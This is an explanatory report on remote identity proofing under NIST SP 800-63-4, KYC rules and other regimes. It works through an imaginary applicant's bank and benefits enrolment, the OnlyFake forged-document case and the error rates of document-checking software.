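# Remote identity proofing when documents and faces can be synthesized and AI agents act for people

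## What identity proofing is and how standards grade it

Identity proofing means establishing, to a stated degree of confidence, that an applicant is a particular real person. Banks do it before they open accounts, and governments do it before they pay benefits. Remote identity proofing is done over a network, usually with the applicant's own phone, a photo of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face.

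In the United States, the reference text is Special Publication 800-63, a suite of guidelines from the federal standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes it for federal agencies, but private firms may adopt it. The current edition, SP 800-63-4, has a parent volume on risk and one volume each on proofing (A), logging in (B) and passing an identity from one service to another (C). The proofing volume, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), divides the process into resolution, validation and verification, followed by enrolment.

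### Ana opens an account

Ana, an imaginary applicant, wants to open an account at a bank she has never visited. She downloads the bank's app and enters her name, date of birth, address and Social Security number. She photographs her driver's licence, then turns the camera on herself. A few minutes later, the bank opens her account.

**Resolution** establishes which person Ana claims to be. Many people may share her name, but only one of them has that birth date and licence number. The details used to identify that person are called "core attributes". They include a government identifier, which NIST makes compulsory, and normally a name, a date of birth and an address. The provider should collect no more than it needs to single out one person among those it serves. At this point, it knows almost nothing about who is holding the phone. A fraudster needs only a consistent set of details, either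 stolen from a real person (identity theft) or assembled into a person who does not exist (synthetic identity fraud). For the same reason, knowing a Social Security number does not count as evidence.

**Validation** consists of two separate checks, that the evidence is genuine and that the details are true. The provider inspects the licence for the right format, security features and signs of tampering. It also compares every core attribute with an outside record. The best record is an authoritative one, meaning the issuer's own data or a service with direct access to it, such as the one that American motor vehicle administrators run for driver's licences. A "credible" source is also acceptable if a regulator oversees it and it either holds data that trace back to an issuer or has cross-checked its data.

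An invented person tends to fail the record check unless someone has planted records beforehand. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of opening a credit card under a fake name to create a credit file. When a forged ID card carries a real person's details, they match the records, so only inspecting the card can catch the forgery. Providers must also check death records and must not let failed applicants work out which of their details were right, since a fraudster could use repeated attempts to correct stolen data.

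**Verification** confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant. Ana's provider compares her live face with the portrait on her licence, using an algorithm or a trained employee. It could instead have asked her to return a code sent to an address or phone number on record, report the amount of a tiny deposit, or log in to an account she already holds elsewhere. NIST bars quiz questions about old addresses or car loans for verification, though a provider may still use them as one fraud signal among others. An impostor would have to fake Ana's face, intercept her code or take over her account. NIST's list of threats includes a deepfake video of the person pictured on a stolen licence, fed into the process without passing through a real camera (an injection attack).

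Verification depends heavily on the step before it. If a forged licence carries Ana's details next to the cheat's own portrait, the cheat's real, live face will match it, and detecting fake faces won't catch the fraud. Comparing the face with the photo in the issuer's files helps. Temoshok and colleagues list that as one way to verify the holder of a driver's licence, but they do not require it.

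**Enrolment** turns the applicant into a subscriber. The provider opens an account for Ana, records what evidence it saw and how it checked it, and attaches an authenticator that she will use to log in, such as a passkey on her phone. It also sends a notice to an address it has validated, so that the real Ana may find out if someone else has enrolled in her name. An impostor would therefore want to control that address too.

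An attacker can get through all of these checks without forging anything. In the social engineering case on NIST's list, the victim hands over identity evidence to an attacker posing as a potential employer. In the worst version, Ana completes every step herself, with her own licence and face, for an account that someone else will control.

### The provider and the relying party

The *credential service provider* proofs Ana and keeps the resulting account. The *relying party* acts on the provider's statement of who she is, here by giving her a bank account. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, one organisation can perform several of these functions, or several organisations can share them. A bank that runs its own checks is both provider and relying party, while one that buys the checks from a specialist is only the relying party.

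In that second arrangement, the bank holds an account based on identity checks it did not inspect. NIST therefore requires the provider to document its procedures, show them to the relying parties that use it, and have a way to tell those parties about suspected and confirmed fraud. The relying party must periodically review the provider's fraud controls. Someone buying proofing as a service should read those documents before the provider's marketing material.

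### Where it happens and who is watching

Temoshok and colleagues sort proofing into four types by where it takes place and whether the provider's staff attend. Ana went through *remote unattended* proofing, which is fully automated and runs on her own device. It would have been *remote attended* if she had shown her licence to a trained agent on a secure video call. Fully automated proofing at a machine in a branch lobby would be *on-site unattended*, and proofing by staff at the counter would be *on-site attended*.

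If Ana sits at a kiosk in the branch and talks to an agent on its screen, NIST counts the session as on-site attended, even though the agent may be hundreds of miles away. This is because the provider controls the kiosk and the room, whereas it controls neither the device nor the room when Ana makes a video call from home. In the remote types, the provider judges images from a camera that belongs to the person being checked, who may be lying. Most of the problems that synthetic media cause for proofing start there.

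Providers can combine the types, for instance by checking documents automatically and then finishing on a video call. They may also offer a *trusted referee*, an employee or contractor with extra training who can decide cases that the normal process cannot handle, such as an applicant whose records do not yet show a recent name change.

### How good is a driver's licence?

NIST grades identity evidence as FAIR, STRONG or SUPERIOR. The grade depends on how carefully the issuer checked the person, how well a provider can confirm that the evidence is genuine, and whether the evidence can help show that it belongs to the holder.

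A mobile phone account is FAIR evidence. The operator followed a formal procedure to open it, and the owner can receive a code at its number, but it need not include a picture of anyone. A plastic driver's licence is STRONG because the issuer follows written procedures under regular public oversight and the card must carry a portrait or another biometric. A mobile driver's licence, stored in a phone's wallet, is SUPERIOR. This grade requires the issuer to have dealt with the person in an attended process and to have signed the data cryptographically, so that a provider can detect any change to it.

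So Ana's physical licence gets a lower grade than the digital one on her phone, though the same state issued both. The grade also depends on how the provider reads the evidence. A passport with a chip is SUPERIOR if the provider checks the digital signature, but a provider that only photographs the page can count it as STRONG at most. A buyer therefore can't tell the grade just from knowing that a provider accepts passports.

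### The three levels

Evidence and checks add up to an *identity assurance level*, or IAL.

- **IAL1** asks for one piece of evidence, which can be merely FAIR, and for a check of all core attributes against outside records. Comparing faces is optional, and returning a code sent to a validated address can be enough to tie the applicant to the evidence.
- **IAL2** asks for one SUPERIOR piece, or for two pieces of which at least one is STRONG, and in a remote process the provider must tie the applicant to every piece. All four proofing types qualify, so Ana can reach this level from her sofa.
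- **IAL3** asks for the same evidence as IAL2, but only in an on-site session with a trained agent attending. The provider must also collect and keep a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint or an image of the face.

Ana's plastic licence alone is enough for IAL1. If she also proves that she controls a phone account in her name, she can reach IAL2. She can't reach IAL3 using her own phone.

Each level is defined partly by the attackers it should stop, which matters when a firm chooses one. In its latest revision, NIST repurposed IAL1 as a new level for lower-risk services, so "IAL1" in a 2020 contract means something different from "IAL1" in a 2026 contract. Below all three levels is the option of no proofing, which suits services that don't need to know who their users are.

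### Proofing, logging in and being vouched for

Identity proofing happens once or rarely, while logging in happens every day and establishes less. According to volume B of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), authentication gives reasonable assurance that whoever is using the service today is whoever used it before. Authentication is graded on its own scale, the *authentication assurance level* (AAL). AAL1 requires only one factor, such as a password. AAL2 requires two different factors, and the service must offer a phishing-resistant option. AAL3 requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off the device.

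A high AAL does not repair bad proofing. If an impostor got through Ana's application, even the best security key will only protect the impostor's account from Ana. A service can also require strong login from users whose names it never learns. No level stops a genuine subscriber from willingly sharing her login, and NIST says the levels are meant to guard against theft of secrets, not to prevent deliberate sharing. This gap matters more once people want to give their logins to software.

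Federation lets one firm rely on a sign-in handled by another. Suppose Ana later applies for a loan at another firm, which lets her sign in through the provider where she already has an account. The provider sends the lender an *assertion*, a verifiable statement about her account, and the lender acts on it without checking her passkey itself. The *federation assurance level* (FAL), defined in volume C of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), grades how well the parties protect the assertion. At FAL1, a single assertion may serve several relying parties. At FAL2 and above, it must name exactly one, and the parties must have agreed on terms beforehand. FAL3 also requires proof that Ana herself holds a particular key, so a stolen assertion is useless on its own.

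An organisation picks one grade on each scale. A well-protected message can carry a badly proofed identity, so a lender who sees "FAL2" still doesn't know whether anyone looked at Ana's licence.

### What the law asks of the bank

Know-your-customer (KYC) law requires Ana's bank to identify her. In the United States the duty comes from section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the regulators' staff explain in *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The current text of *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires a bank to have a written identification programme that suits its size and type of business. The neighbouring eCFR rule on anti-money-laundering programmes also requires it to keep monitoring for suspicious transactions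 and, according to risk, to keep its customer information up to date.

The law gives banks leeway in how they verify identity. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, tells banks to verify enough to form "a reasonable belief" that they know the customer's true identity. They can use documents, other methods or both, and need not establish that every detail is accurate, though regulators expect most customers to show an unexpired government-issued ID. The rule doesn't specify how good a face match has to be or whether a photo of a licence is enough, which is probably the main reason firms borrow technical standards. A bank can use a published scale to write a requirement into a contract, and can cite it when an examiner asks why the bank trusted a selfie.

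Other organizations can also rely on the bank's identification of Ana. NIST counts a bank account as FAIR evidence because banks must identify their customers, so her new account can help her prove who she is elsewhere. If the bank misidentified her, the error carries over to any organization that accepts the account as evidence.

### Why NIST rewrote the guidelines

NIST introduced separate scales for proofing, login and federation in the third revision of its guidelines, published in 2017. Before that, a single document covered authentication as one subject. NIST began collecting views on what to change in June 2020 and published drafts of the fourth revision in December 2022 and August 2024. The first draft drew nearly 4,000 comments and the second about 2,000, according to *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025), a NIST briefing on the final version. The final text came out in July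 2025.

NIST presents the revision as a response to changes in the digital landscape since 2017. The changes it lists include wider fraud requirements for proofing, controls against injected video and forged media, support for synced passkeys, and the addition of user-controlled digital wallets to the model. Organisations are still moving to the new revision. ATARC's *Implementation Guide* (2026), produced by an identity management group, explains the change from the third revision to the fourth. In October 2026, NIST announced a hub of implementation resources for the parent volume (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025).

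NIST did not treat AI as a separate kind of threat. Temoshok and colleagues reason that attackers with AI tools are still committing forgery, impersonation and automated enrolment, perhaps at greater scale, and that the standard's controls address those attacks. That is a sensible way to write a standard, but it assumes that checks on a photographed licence or a moving face still work when forgeries are much better and take much less skill and time to make.

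The other open question is what proof of Ana's identity establishes about software that acts in her name. Ana may soon prefer to have an AI agent, software that takes actions on other systems with limited human supervision, open the account for her and then use it. NIST's definitions of proofing cover only natural persons, and the parent volume, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), does not explicitly address access to programming interfaces on a person's behalf.

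## Choosing the rules and the assurance level that apply

Before comparing products, an organisation has to work out which rules apply to it and how sure it needs to be of each applicant's identity. The American rule requiring Ana's bank to identify her doesn't specify an assurance level. A federal agency that pays her a benefit must use NIST's method to choose a level, but may then depart from the result if it documents why.

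### From harm to level

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, a chapter of the parent volume, sets out five steps. First, the organisation describes its service, the groups of people who use it, and everyone a failure could hurt, which can include people who never log in, such as the neighbours of a power plant with online controls. Each user group gets its own assessment because an impostor would do very different damage in each role. An income tax site, for example, might serve citizens checking their own returns, preparers filing for clients, and administrators who hand out privileges.

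Second, the organisation estimates what would happen if an intruder got in as a member of each group. NIST requires it to consider at least five kinds of harm: to the organisation's mission, to trust and reputation, to the confidentiality of information, to finances, and to life, health or the environment. The organisation rates each as low (a limited effect), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic), then combines the ratings into one for the group.

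NIST lets an organisation choose how to combine the ratings. It may take the highest one, or weight the categories and average them. If a service rates moderate for financial loss and low for the other four harms, the first method gives moderate, while a plain average comes out very close to low. The organisation must document its formula and use it for all its services, so it can't choose a different one to suit each service. Still, a reviewer who wants to know why a service ended up at a low level should check the formula early.

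Third, the organisation uses the rating to set an initial level. Low impact gives IAL1, moderate gives IAL2 and high gives IAL3. It may also find that it needs no proofing, because the service uses no personal information or can accept what users enter about themselves without checking it.

NIST also describes the typical user at each level, which is a useful check on the ratings. At IAL1, users can see and edit some of their own personal information, but they can't commit fraud directly through the service or receive a payment until someone completes an offline or manual step. At IAL2, they can change financial details, such as the account that receives a payment, or see other people's personal information. IAL3 is for administrators and people with direct access to many highly sensitive records. For most consumer services, the choice between IAL1 and IAL2 depends on whether a user can move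 money.

The fourth step is tailoring. The earlier steps consider only the harm of letting the wrong person in, and tailoring adds the harm that the checks do. The organisation must assess the effect on privacy, the burden on legitimate users (some of whom will give up or fail), and how well the controls suit the threats that the service faces. It can then raise or lower the level, replace a required control with a comparable one, which NIST calls a compensating control, or add a supplemental control. NIST requires these assessments but doesn't require any change as a result.

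All of this goes into a *Digital Identity Acceptance Statement*, which records the initial level, the final level and the reasons for any difference. Cost is not a formal input to the method, but an organisation that changes a level or control to save money must say so in the statement. Providers that depart from the standard must also write a statement, and their customers must review it. It is a good document to request from a vendor selling "IAL2", since the vendor may have replaced a control the buyer was counting on.

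The fifth step is to keep checking that the controls work. NIST requires organisations to follow new fraud tactics and regularly reassess their controls against them. An assessment that assumed good forgeries were rare and expensive now needs to be reviewed.

Federal agencies can also use the *Digital Identity Risk Assessment Playbook* (2025) from GSA, which runs shared services for the US government. Version 2.0 takes account of the new revision but is dated 15 June 2025, some weeks before NIST released the final text, so agencies should check it against that text.

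### The attackers each level should stop

NIST describes the attacks each level should counter. IAL1 should limit attacks that scale easily, such as bots submitting benefit claims with stolen data, and protect against synthetic identities and the misuse of compromised personal information. IAL2 should also limit targeted attacks and protect against "basic evidence falsification", stolen evidence and basic social engineering. IAL3 should limit more sophisticated attacks and protect against "advanced evidence falsification", more advanced social engineering, and repudiation, where people later deny having enrolled.

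The descriptions of the levels don't define "basic" or "advanced". The evidence rules don't clarify these terms either, because IAL3 accepts the same evidence as IAL2 and allows the same ways of checking that it is genuine. IAL3's extra protection comes mainly from the attended on-site session, where the pictures aren't taken on the applicant's own phone.

### Whether "basic" still means anything

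A critic could argue that generative AI has reduced what IAL2 covers. IAL2 promises protection only against basic forgery, and if "advanced" forgery meant the kind that only a specialist could produce, amateurs can now produce much of it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, says in its 2025 survey of emerging risks, *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, that deepfakes used to take significant expertise and resources, whereas anyone with a smartphone and an internet connection can now make a convincing one within minutes. Europol told FATF that low-skilled offenders now use off-the-shelf tools for frauds that once needed an expert, while skilled criminals use AI to automate complex attacks.

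Whether this argument works depends on what "basic" measures. If it measures the attacker's effort, a good fake that takes five minutes to make is a basic attack, and IAL2 covers it. IAL2 then covers more attacks than it used to, though providers may fail to stop them. If "basic" measures the quality of the forgery, IAL2 never covered good fakes, and a relying party that chose it for a service that moves money is exposed to fakes that no provider is obliged to stop.

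The text of the standard fits the first reading better. NIST lists deepfake video among the threats to proofing, and its rules on forged media apply at every assurance level to any remote process that photographs documents, captures faces or uses video. But NIST concedes that live capture of documents and liveness checks "are not sufficient to address all possible cases" of injected or forged media. So IAL2 seems to include a commitment to resist AI-made forgeries, even though NIST doubts that the available tools can fully meet it.

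It is harder to say how often identity checks fail in practice. FATF describes one jurisdiction where criminals merged details of victims and suspects into hybrid identities, opened bank accounts with them and got past facial recognition. That shows the attack can work, but FATF doesn't count the attempts that failed. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) goes further, describing AI as "defeating the identity checks on which onboarding depends". It presents the findings of an October summit of about 170 people who work on financial crime. They see the losses, but this is their view, and the summary gives no figure for it.

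*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory experiment by Li and colleagues in which a single photograph was enough to animate a face that could get past representative commercial liveness systems. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is extending its tests of remote identity products to cover deepfakes and AI-generated IDs. These tests should help show how well the products detect them.

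A good reply to the critic is that IAL2 involves more than looking at pictures. The details on even a perfect image of a licence must match outside records, and the applicant may have to return a code sent to the real person's phone or address. If the provider checks an issuer's cryptographic signature, a better image generator doesn't help the forger. Where the provider relies on pictures, the protection was never complete, because NIST lets an automated document checker accept up to one forgery in ten.

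I would therefore limit the critic's claim to one version of IAL2, the photographed document with a matching selfie, where it looks right. The claim is weak when applied to signed credentials, and a relying party can't tell from the label "IAL2" which version it is getting.

### Evidence and pathways at IAL2

At IAL2, NIST accepts a FAIR piece of evidence with a STRONG one, two STRONG pieces, or a single SUPERIOR one. A remote provider must tie the applicant to every piece, but at a staffed counter the strongest is enough. NIST groups the ways of doing this into three pathways, which providers may combine:

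- The Non-Biometric Pathway uses no automated face matching. A trained employee compares the applicant's face with the portrait, or the applicant returns a code. For STRONG or SUPERIOR evidence, the code must go by post to an address that appears on the evidence and that an authoritative source has confirmed.
- The Digital Evidence Pathway relies on control of an account or credential. The applicant might pass one of the deposit, code or login checks described earlier, or unlock a digital wallet and present signed data from it.
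- The Biometric Pathway uses an algorithm to compare a live sample, usually of the face, with the portrait on the evidence or in the issuer's records.

Ana can reach IAL2 with her plastic licence, checked by a face match, and her phone account, checked by a code, but the provider then depends on a photo of a card and a video of a face. She can also reach IAL2 by unlocking her phone and presenting signed data from the mobile licence in its wallet, and no one has to judge a picture. The signature on a passport chip shows that the contents are genuine, but the chip can't check who is holding it, so the provider still needs a face match or another pathway.

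NIST considers codes sent by post a reasonable deterrent to mass fraud because they slow attackers down, but relatives and close associates can intercept them. Mail-forwarding fraud is another risk.

Two pieces of evidence can also be less independent than they look. If a bank opened an account after accepting a forged licence, the account and the licence could later form a valid IAL2 pair elsewhere, although both depend on the same forgery. A provider that accepts such pairs has reason to ask how old the account is.

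A provider that offers several pathways must record which ones each subscriber used and make that information available to relying parties. A bank, for example, could use it to set lower transfer limits for customers who enrolled with a photographed card.

### What other regimes require

NIST's levels are only one of the schemes a firm may encounter, and firms that work across borders will encounter several. The US customer identification rule sets the outcome a bank must achieve and lets the bank choose the method. According to AMLP Forum, an anti-money-laundering group, a US executive order called "Restoring Integrity" strengthens due diligence and identity checks, so banks should find out whether their examiners now expect more.

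FATF writes standards that countries put into national law. Its Recommendation 10 calls for firms to identify customers using reliable and independent documents, data or information. Its 2020 guidance on digital identity adds that firms should take a risk-based approach to relying on digital ID systems. FATF (2025) approved the AI and deepfakes paper at its October plenary. The paper warns that many anti-money-laundering systems can't detect synthetic content and that compliance frameworks have yet to catch up. It describes countries that encourage more advanced liveness checks but doesn't set a testing requirement. The June 2026 plenary didn't announce new digital identity guidance, although FATF (2026) put fraud at the top of its agenda for the British presidency, which runs to June 2028.

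In the European Union, the main text is the 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027. It lets firms verify a customer from an identity document, supplemented where relevant by independent sources, or from an electronic ID that reaches "substantial" or "high" under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification. In a March 2025 draft of the technical standards that will fill in the detail, the European Banking Authority made electronic IDs the first choice for remote customers and document capture the fallback. The regulation gave AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, until 10 July 2026 to submit its own draft, and firms should plan around the text that the European Commission adopts. *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) describes a similar shift in American policy, with NIST, Congress and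 the Treasury advancing cryptographic identity.

The most specific European text on proofing is TS 119 461, from the standards body ETSI. It covers trust services, such as those that issue certificates for electronic signatures, so it doesn't automatically bind a bank. Rantahalvari and colleagues explain that version 2.1.1 introduced baseline and extended levels of proofing and required independent testing of defences against biometric injection attacks under the European specification CEN/TS 18099. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the ETSI standard covers face-to-face, remote attended and remote unattended proofing, and that an international counterpart to the injection test is still in development.

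The British equivalent is Good Practice Guide 45, government guidance that scores the strength and validity of the evidence, the history of the identity, the risk of fraud and the match with the person. Together, the scores give low, medium, high or very high confidence. Liang (2026) reports in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* that UK Finance, the banking trade body, called in October for clearer rules, partly because AI agents raise new questions about authorisation and liability.

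| Regime | Status | Requirement for remote onboarding | Testing against forged or injected media |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Final since July 2025; compulsory for US federal agencies, voluntary for others | An assessed level, with matching evidence and checks | Forged media: yes, but the provider may run the tests. Injection: technical controls, with no compulsory independent test |
| US customer identification rule | In force for banks | A reasonable belief that the bank knows the customer's true identity | No |
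| FATF digital identity guidance (2020) and AI paper (2025) | Guidance and a risk warning; neither binds firms directly | Reliable, independent identity data and a risk-based use of digital ID | No |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Applies from July 2027 | An identity document, or an electronic ID at eIDAS substantial or high | Not in the regulation itself; firms must check the technical standards |
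| eIDAS levels | In force; they grade electronic ID schemes as low, substantial or high | Proofing rules for whoever issues the electronic ID | The levels name no specific test |
| ETSI TS 119 461 | Version 2.1.1, for trust services | Proofing at a baseline or extended level | Yes, an independent test of biometric injection defences |
| UK Good Practice Guide 45 | Government guidance | Scores that add up to a confidence level | No specific laboratory test in the text as it stood in 2025 |

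A bank can therefore satisfy American identification law without seeing any test results on forged media. If it wants them, it has to require them in its contract, and the NIST and ETSI requirements each cover part of what it needs. NIST requires the provider to test its media analysis software on "available" forgeries and to disclose, on request, which kinds it used and how many the software missed. Because the provider chooses the forgeries, a low miss rate on old samples is weak evidence of how well the software detects new ones. ETSI requires an independent tester, but the test covers face capture, so a provider could pass it and still be poor at detecting forged documents. A careful buyer would ask for both sets of results, with dates.

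American buyers can also use a resource hub that NIST launched after it published SP 800-63-4. The hub includes conformance criteria, which should make it easier to check a vendor's claim to meet the standard (Singal, 2026, *NIST launches resource hub to support SP 800-63-4 implementation*).

### One applicant, two decisions

Suppose that Ana applies to her bank and to a federal benefits agency in the same week, with the same licence and phone.

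The bank must follow the customer identification rule, and it also chooses to apply NIST's method to its user group, new retail customers. An impostor could run up debts in Ana's name or pass stolen money through the account, so the bank rates financial loss as moderate. A new account holds little information to steal, so the bank rates the harm from information theft as low. It uses the highest rating, moderate, which gives IAL2. The user profile also supports IAL2, because customers can move money as soon as the account opens.

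The bank considers the threats it faces when it tailors the level. FATF describes a laundering scheme that moves money through hundreds of "mule" accounts, held by people who lend their names to criminals, and uses deepfakes when identity is checked. IAL3 would make this harder, but every applicant would have to go to a branch or a kiosk. So the bank stays at IAL2 and adds controls. It asks for a mobile licence first. Customers who use a plastic card get low limits for the first few weeks, while the bank watches for warning signs that FATF lists, such as withdrawals straight after deposits or one device serving several customers.

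The agency cannot choose the method, and it has more user groups. Claimants who only look up a claim's status fit the IAL1 profile. Those who choose or change the account that receives their payments fit IAL2. Caseworkers who can open thousands of files are candidates for IAL3. Ana could start at IAL1 and move up to IAL2 when she needs to enter her bank details, since NIST recommends that providers allow this. She would log in with the strongest method on her account and then supply only the additional evidence.

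The agency's impact ratings may also come out higher. If an impostor diverts Ana's benefit, she could lose her housing, which is among the harms that NIST lists. An agency that rates this harm as severe and bases the assurance level on its highest rating would require IAL3 for every claimant who can change a payment. They would all need an attended on-site session, including those who are ill or live far from an office. Tailoring would let the agency settle on IAL2 instead, have staff review any change of payment account before money goes out, and explain the decision in its acceptance statement.

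The agency also faces different threats from the bank. NIST notes that some benefits programmes are more prone to collusion and to fraud by family members. A code sent by post would do little to stop a relative who shares Ana's letterbox, so the agency might require a face comparison or a wallet credential before letting her change where the money goes. The wallet option is becoming easier to offer. Kimery (2026) reports in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* that the government's shared sign-in service now supports mobile licences.

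Some claimants will have neither a recent phone nor a current licence. For people remote proofing leaves out, NIST suggests appointments at a community centre, a post office or their home. The bank could do the same but has less reason to, because an applicant it turns away can try another bank, while Ana can't get her benefit from a different government.

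## Checking an identity document that may have been generated

Ana's bank and her benefits agency will probably both start with a photo of her driver's licence, and both need to know whether the photo shows a card that her state issued. Forgers used to need a convincing card, but a remote applicant needs only a convincing picture of one, which software can now make.

### OnlyFake

The best-documented seller of such pictures is OnlyFake, a website whose creator pleaded guilty in New York on 26 February 2026. According to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, customers could order images of driver's licences for all fifty states, American passports, Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries. They chose whether the result looked like a scan or a photo of a document lying on a table,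 and could buy packages of up to 1,000 with cryptocurrency. Customers generated at least 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024.

The creator, Yurii Nazarenko, began by forging documents by hand. He told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that one good fake passport used to take him up to a week of editing. He then made templates, built a website that filled them in with a customer's details, and added generative AI once it became mainstream. Most of the saving in labour may therefore have come from ordinary automation, and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention AI. Customers paid $15 for a fake that had once taken a skilled forger up to a week to make.

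Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. At $15 each, that would be 80,000 documents, so the true number may be well above the prosecutors' minimum, though changes in cryptocurrency prices could explain part of the gap. Romania had extradited him in September 2025, and he faced up to 15 years in prison. The judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Cox reports that the site inspired copycats, some of which the FBI has shut down, and that North Korean workers with fake identities used OnlyFake to get IT jobs.

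Prosecutors say the fakes let customers get around identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, but they don't say how many fakes failed, which would have depended on the checks each firm ran.

### The check, step by step

NIST requires providers to photograph the document during the session (live capture). Many financial institutions instead accept uploaded scans or photographs, according to prosecutors in the OnlyFake case. A generated image only has to look right to pass an upload check. With live capture, the forger must also either show the image to the camera, on a screen or as a print (a presentation attack), or inject it into the video stream. Injection calls for separate defences that examine the device and the stream.

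**Document presence check.** This step, also called document liveness, tests whether a physical document is in front of the camera. NIST accepts passive checks, which analyse the images, and active ones, which might ask Ana to tilt her card. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of document forgery and its detection, explains that screens leave interference patterns in a photo and ordinary printing leaves a pattern of dots. The check can therefore catch a generated licence shown on a laptop screen or printed on photo paper, however good the image is. It is much less useful against an injected image, which carries no trace of a screen or paper, and against an image printed on a plastic card, because a real card is in front of the camera.

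**Inspection of security features.** The software compares the photo with reference data on that state's licences, such as the layout, the typeface, the fine background lines and any hologram that the camera can pick up. A card may have a dozen protections, but the check may use only a few. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, cautions in *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024) that a phone working in visible light can't capture every feature. Raised lettering and ultraviolet ink, which a clerk can check with the card in hand, don't help a bank that has only a photo.

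Generative AI has probably weakened this step more than any other. Many older detectors look for signs that someone altered a genuine document, such as a patch of background that doesn't match its surroundings. Das and colleagues point out that a fully generated document was not made from a genuine original, so detectors can't depend on the card material or on traces of printing and scanning. They recommend checking whether the layout fits the official template and whether the fields agree with each other.

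Researchers disagree about how convincing generated documents are. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) found that several families of public image generators imitated a document's appearance but not its structure or forensic detail. He concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of fakes that would satisfy a forensic examiner. Das and colleagues partly agree, reporting that AI edits often leave mismatched fonts and overlapping characters, especially in non-Latin scripts. But remote checks use phone photos, where blur, glare and compression can hide such faults, and OnlyFake's templates supplied the structure that image generators lacked. Image models also improve quickly, so Vinogradov's January 2026 result is weak evidence about what forgers can do by the end of the year.

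**Comparison with the machine-readable data.** A passport has a block of coded text at the bottom of the photo page, the machine-readable zone (MRZ), and an American licence has a barcode on the back. If either is present, NIST requires the software to compare it with the printed details. This catches a forger who changes the printed birth date and forgets the barcode, but not a program that fills in both from the same data. Nazarenko was already editing the MRZ when he worked by hand. Unlike the signed data in a passport chip or a mobile licence, an ordinary barcode or MRZ can show only that the document's details are consistent with each other.

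**Lookup in an outside record.** The provider then compares Ana's details with an authoritative or credible source. The quality of the picture doesn't affect this comparison. As with any forgery, the lookup should catch an invented person but not someone using a real person's stolen details.

The lookup's value depends on which source the provider queries and which details it checks. A query that includes the licence number and expiry date will stop a forger who knows only the name and birth date. A query to a credit bureau may confirm that Ana exists and lives at her address without confirming anything about the card. An American bank that accepts foreign passports may have no access to the issuer's records, which makes OnlyFake's 56 foreign passports more worrying than its 50 licences.

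So a provider that accepts uploads and checks them against a weak source is vulnerable to a $15 picture. If the provider uses live capture, a presence check and the issuer's own records, the forger needs stolen data, a way to get past the camera, and an image that passes inspection. Inspection matters most when the licence pairs Ana's details with the forger's portrait, because the forger's face will then match it.

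### What "one in ten" means

NIST requires software that checks photographed documents to keep two error rates at 0.1 or less. The document false acceptance rate (DFAR) is the share of fraudulent documents that the software accepts as valid, and the document false rejection rate (DFRR) is the share of genuine documents that it rejects as invalid.

The limits are based on how well products performed in tests, not on an estimate of how much fraud a bank can bear. In an earlier demonstration, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 12 document systems on 1,000 genuine state IDs and 1,000 fakes. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the department then recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10 percent, and that NIST included this recommendation in its guidelines. Accuracy varied with the state that issued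 the card and the phone that photographed it, so a product that wrongly refuses 5 percent of licences on average could refuse a much higher share of one state's.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to Ana's bank, 1 percent of them with forged documents, and the software is exactly at both limits.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged documents | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Genuine documents | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
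| Total | 8,920 | 1,080 | 10,000 |

If 100 of 10,000 applicants submit forged documents, and the software classifies 90 percent of forgeries and 90 percent of genuine documents correctly, it refuses 90 forgeries and 990 honest people and lets ten forgeries pass. Only about 8 percent of the 1,080 refusals involve a forgery, because honest applicants are so much more common.

A bank shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence of fraud or blacklist the applicant. It should let the applicant present another document or a signed credential, or have a trained reviewer check the case. Reviewers see eleven genuine cards for each forgery and may get used to approving cards. NIST requires providers to train reviewers and reassess them at least once a year, but it sets no maximum error rate for them. A provider can therefore meet the 0.1 limits with its software and then let forgeries through in manual review.

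These proportions depend on how much fraud there is. If forgers made up 10 percent of applicants, perhaps during an organised attack, 100 forgeries would pass and half of all refusals would be correct. Cheap forgeries make such attacks easier. Someone who submitted OnlyFake's full package of 1,000 documents to a system at NIST's limit could expect up to 100 to pass, if the fakes were no better than the ones in the provider's test. Adjusting the document software isn't enough to fix that. A bank also needs to limit how many applications come from one device and look for the same background or portrait across many applications.

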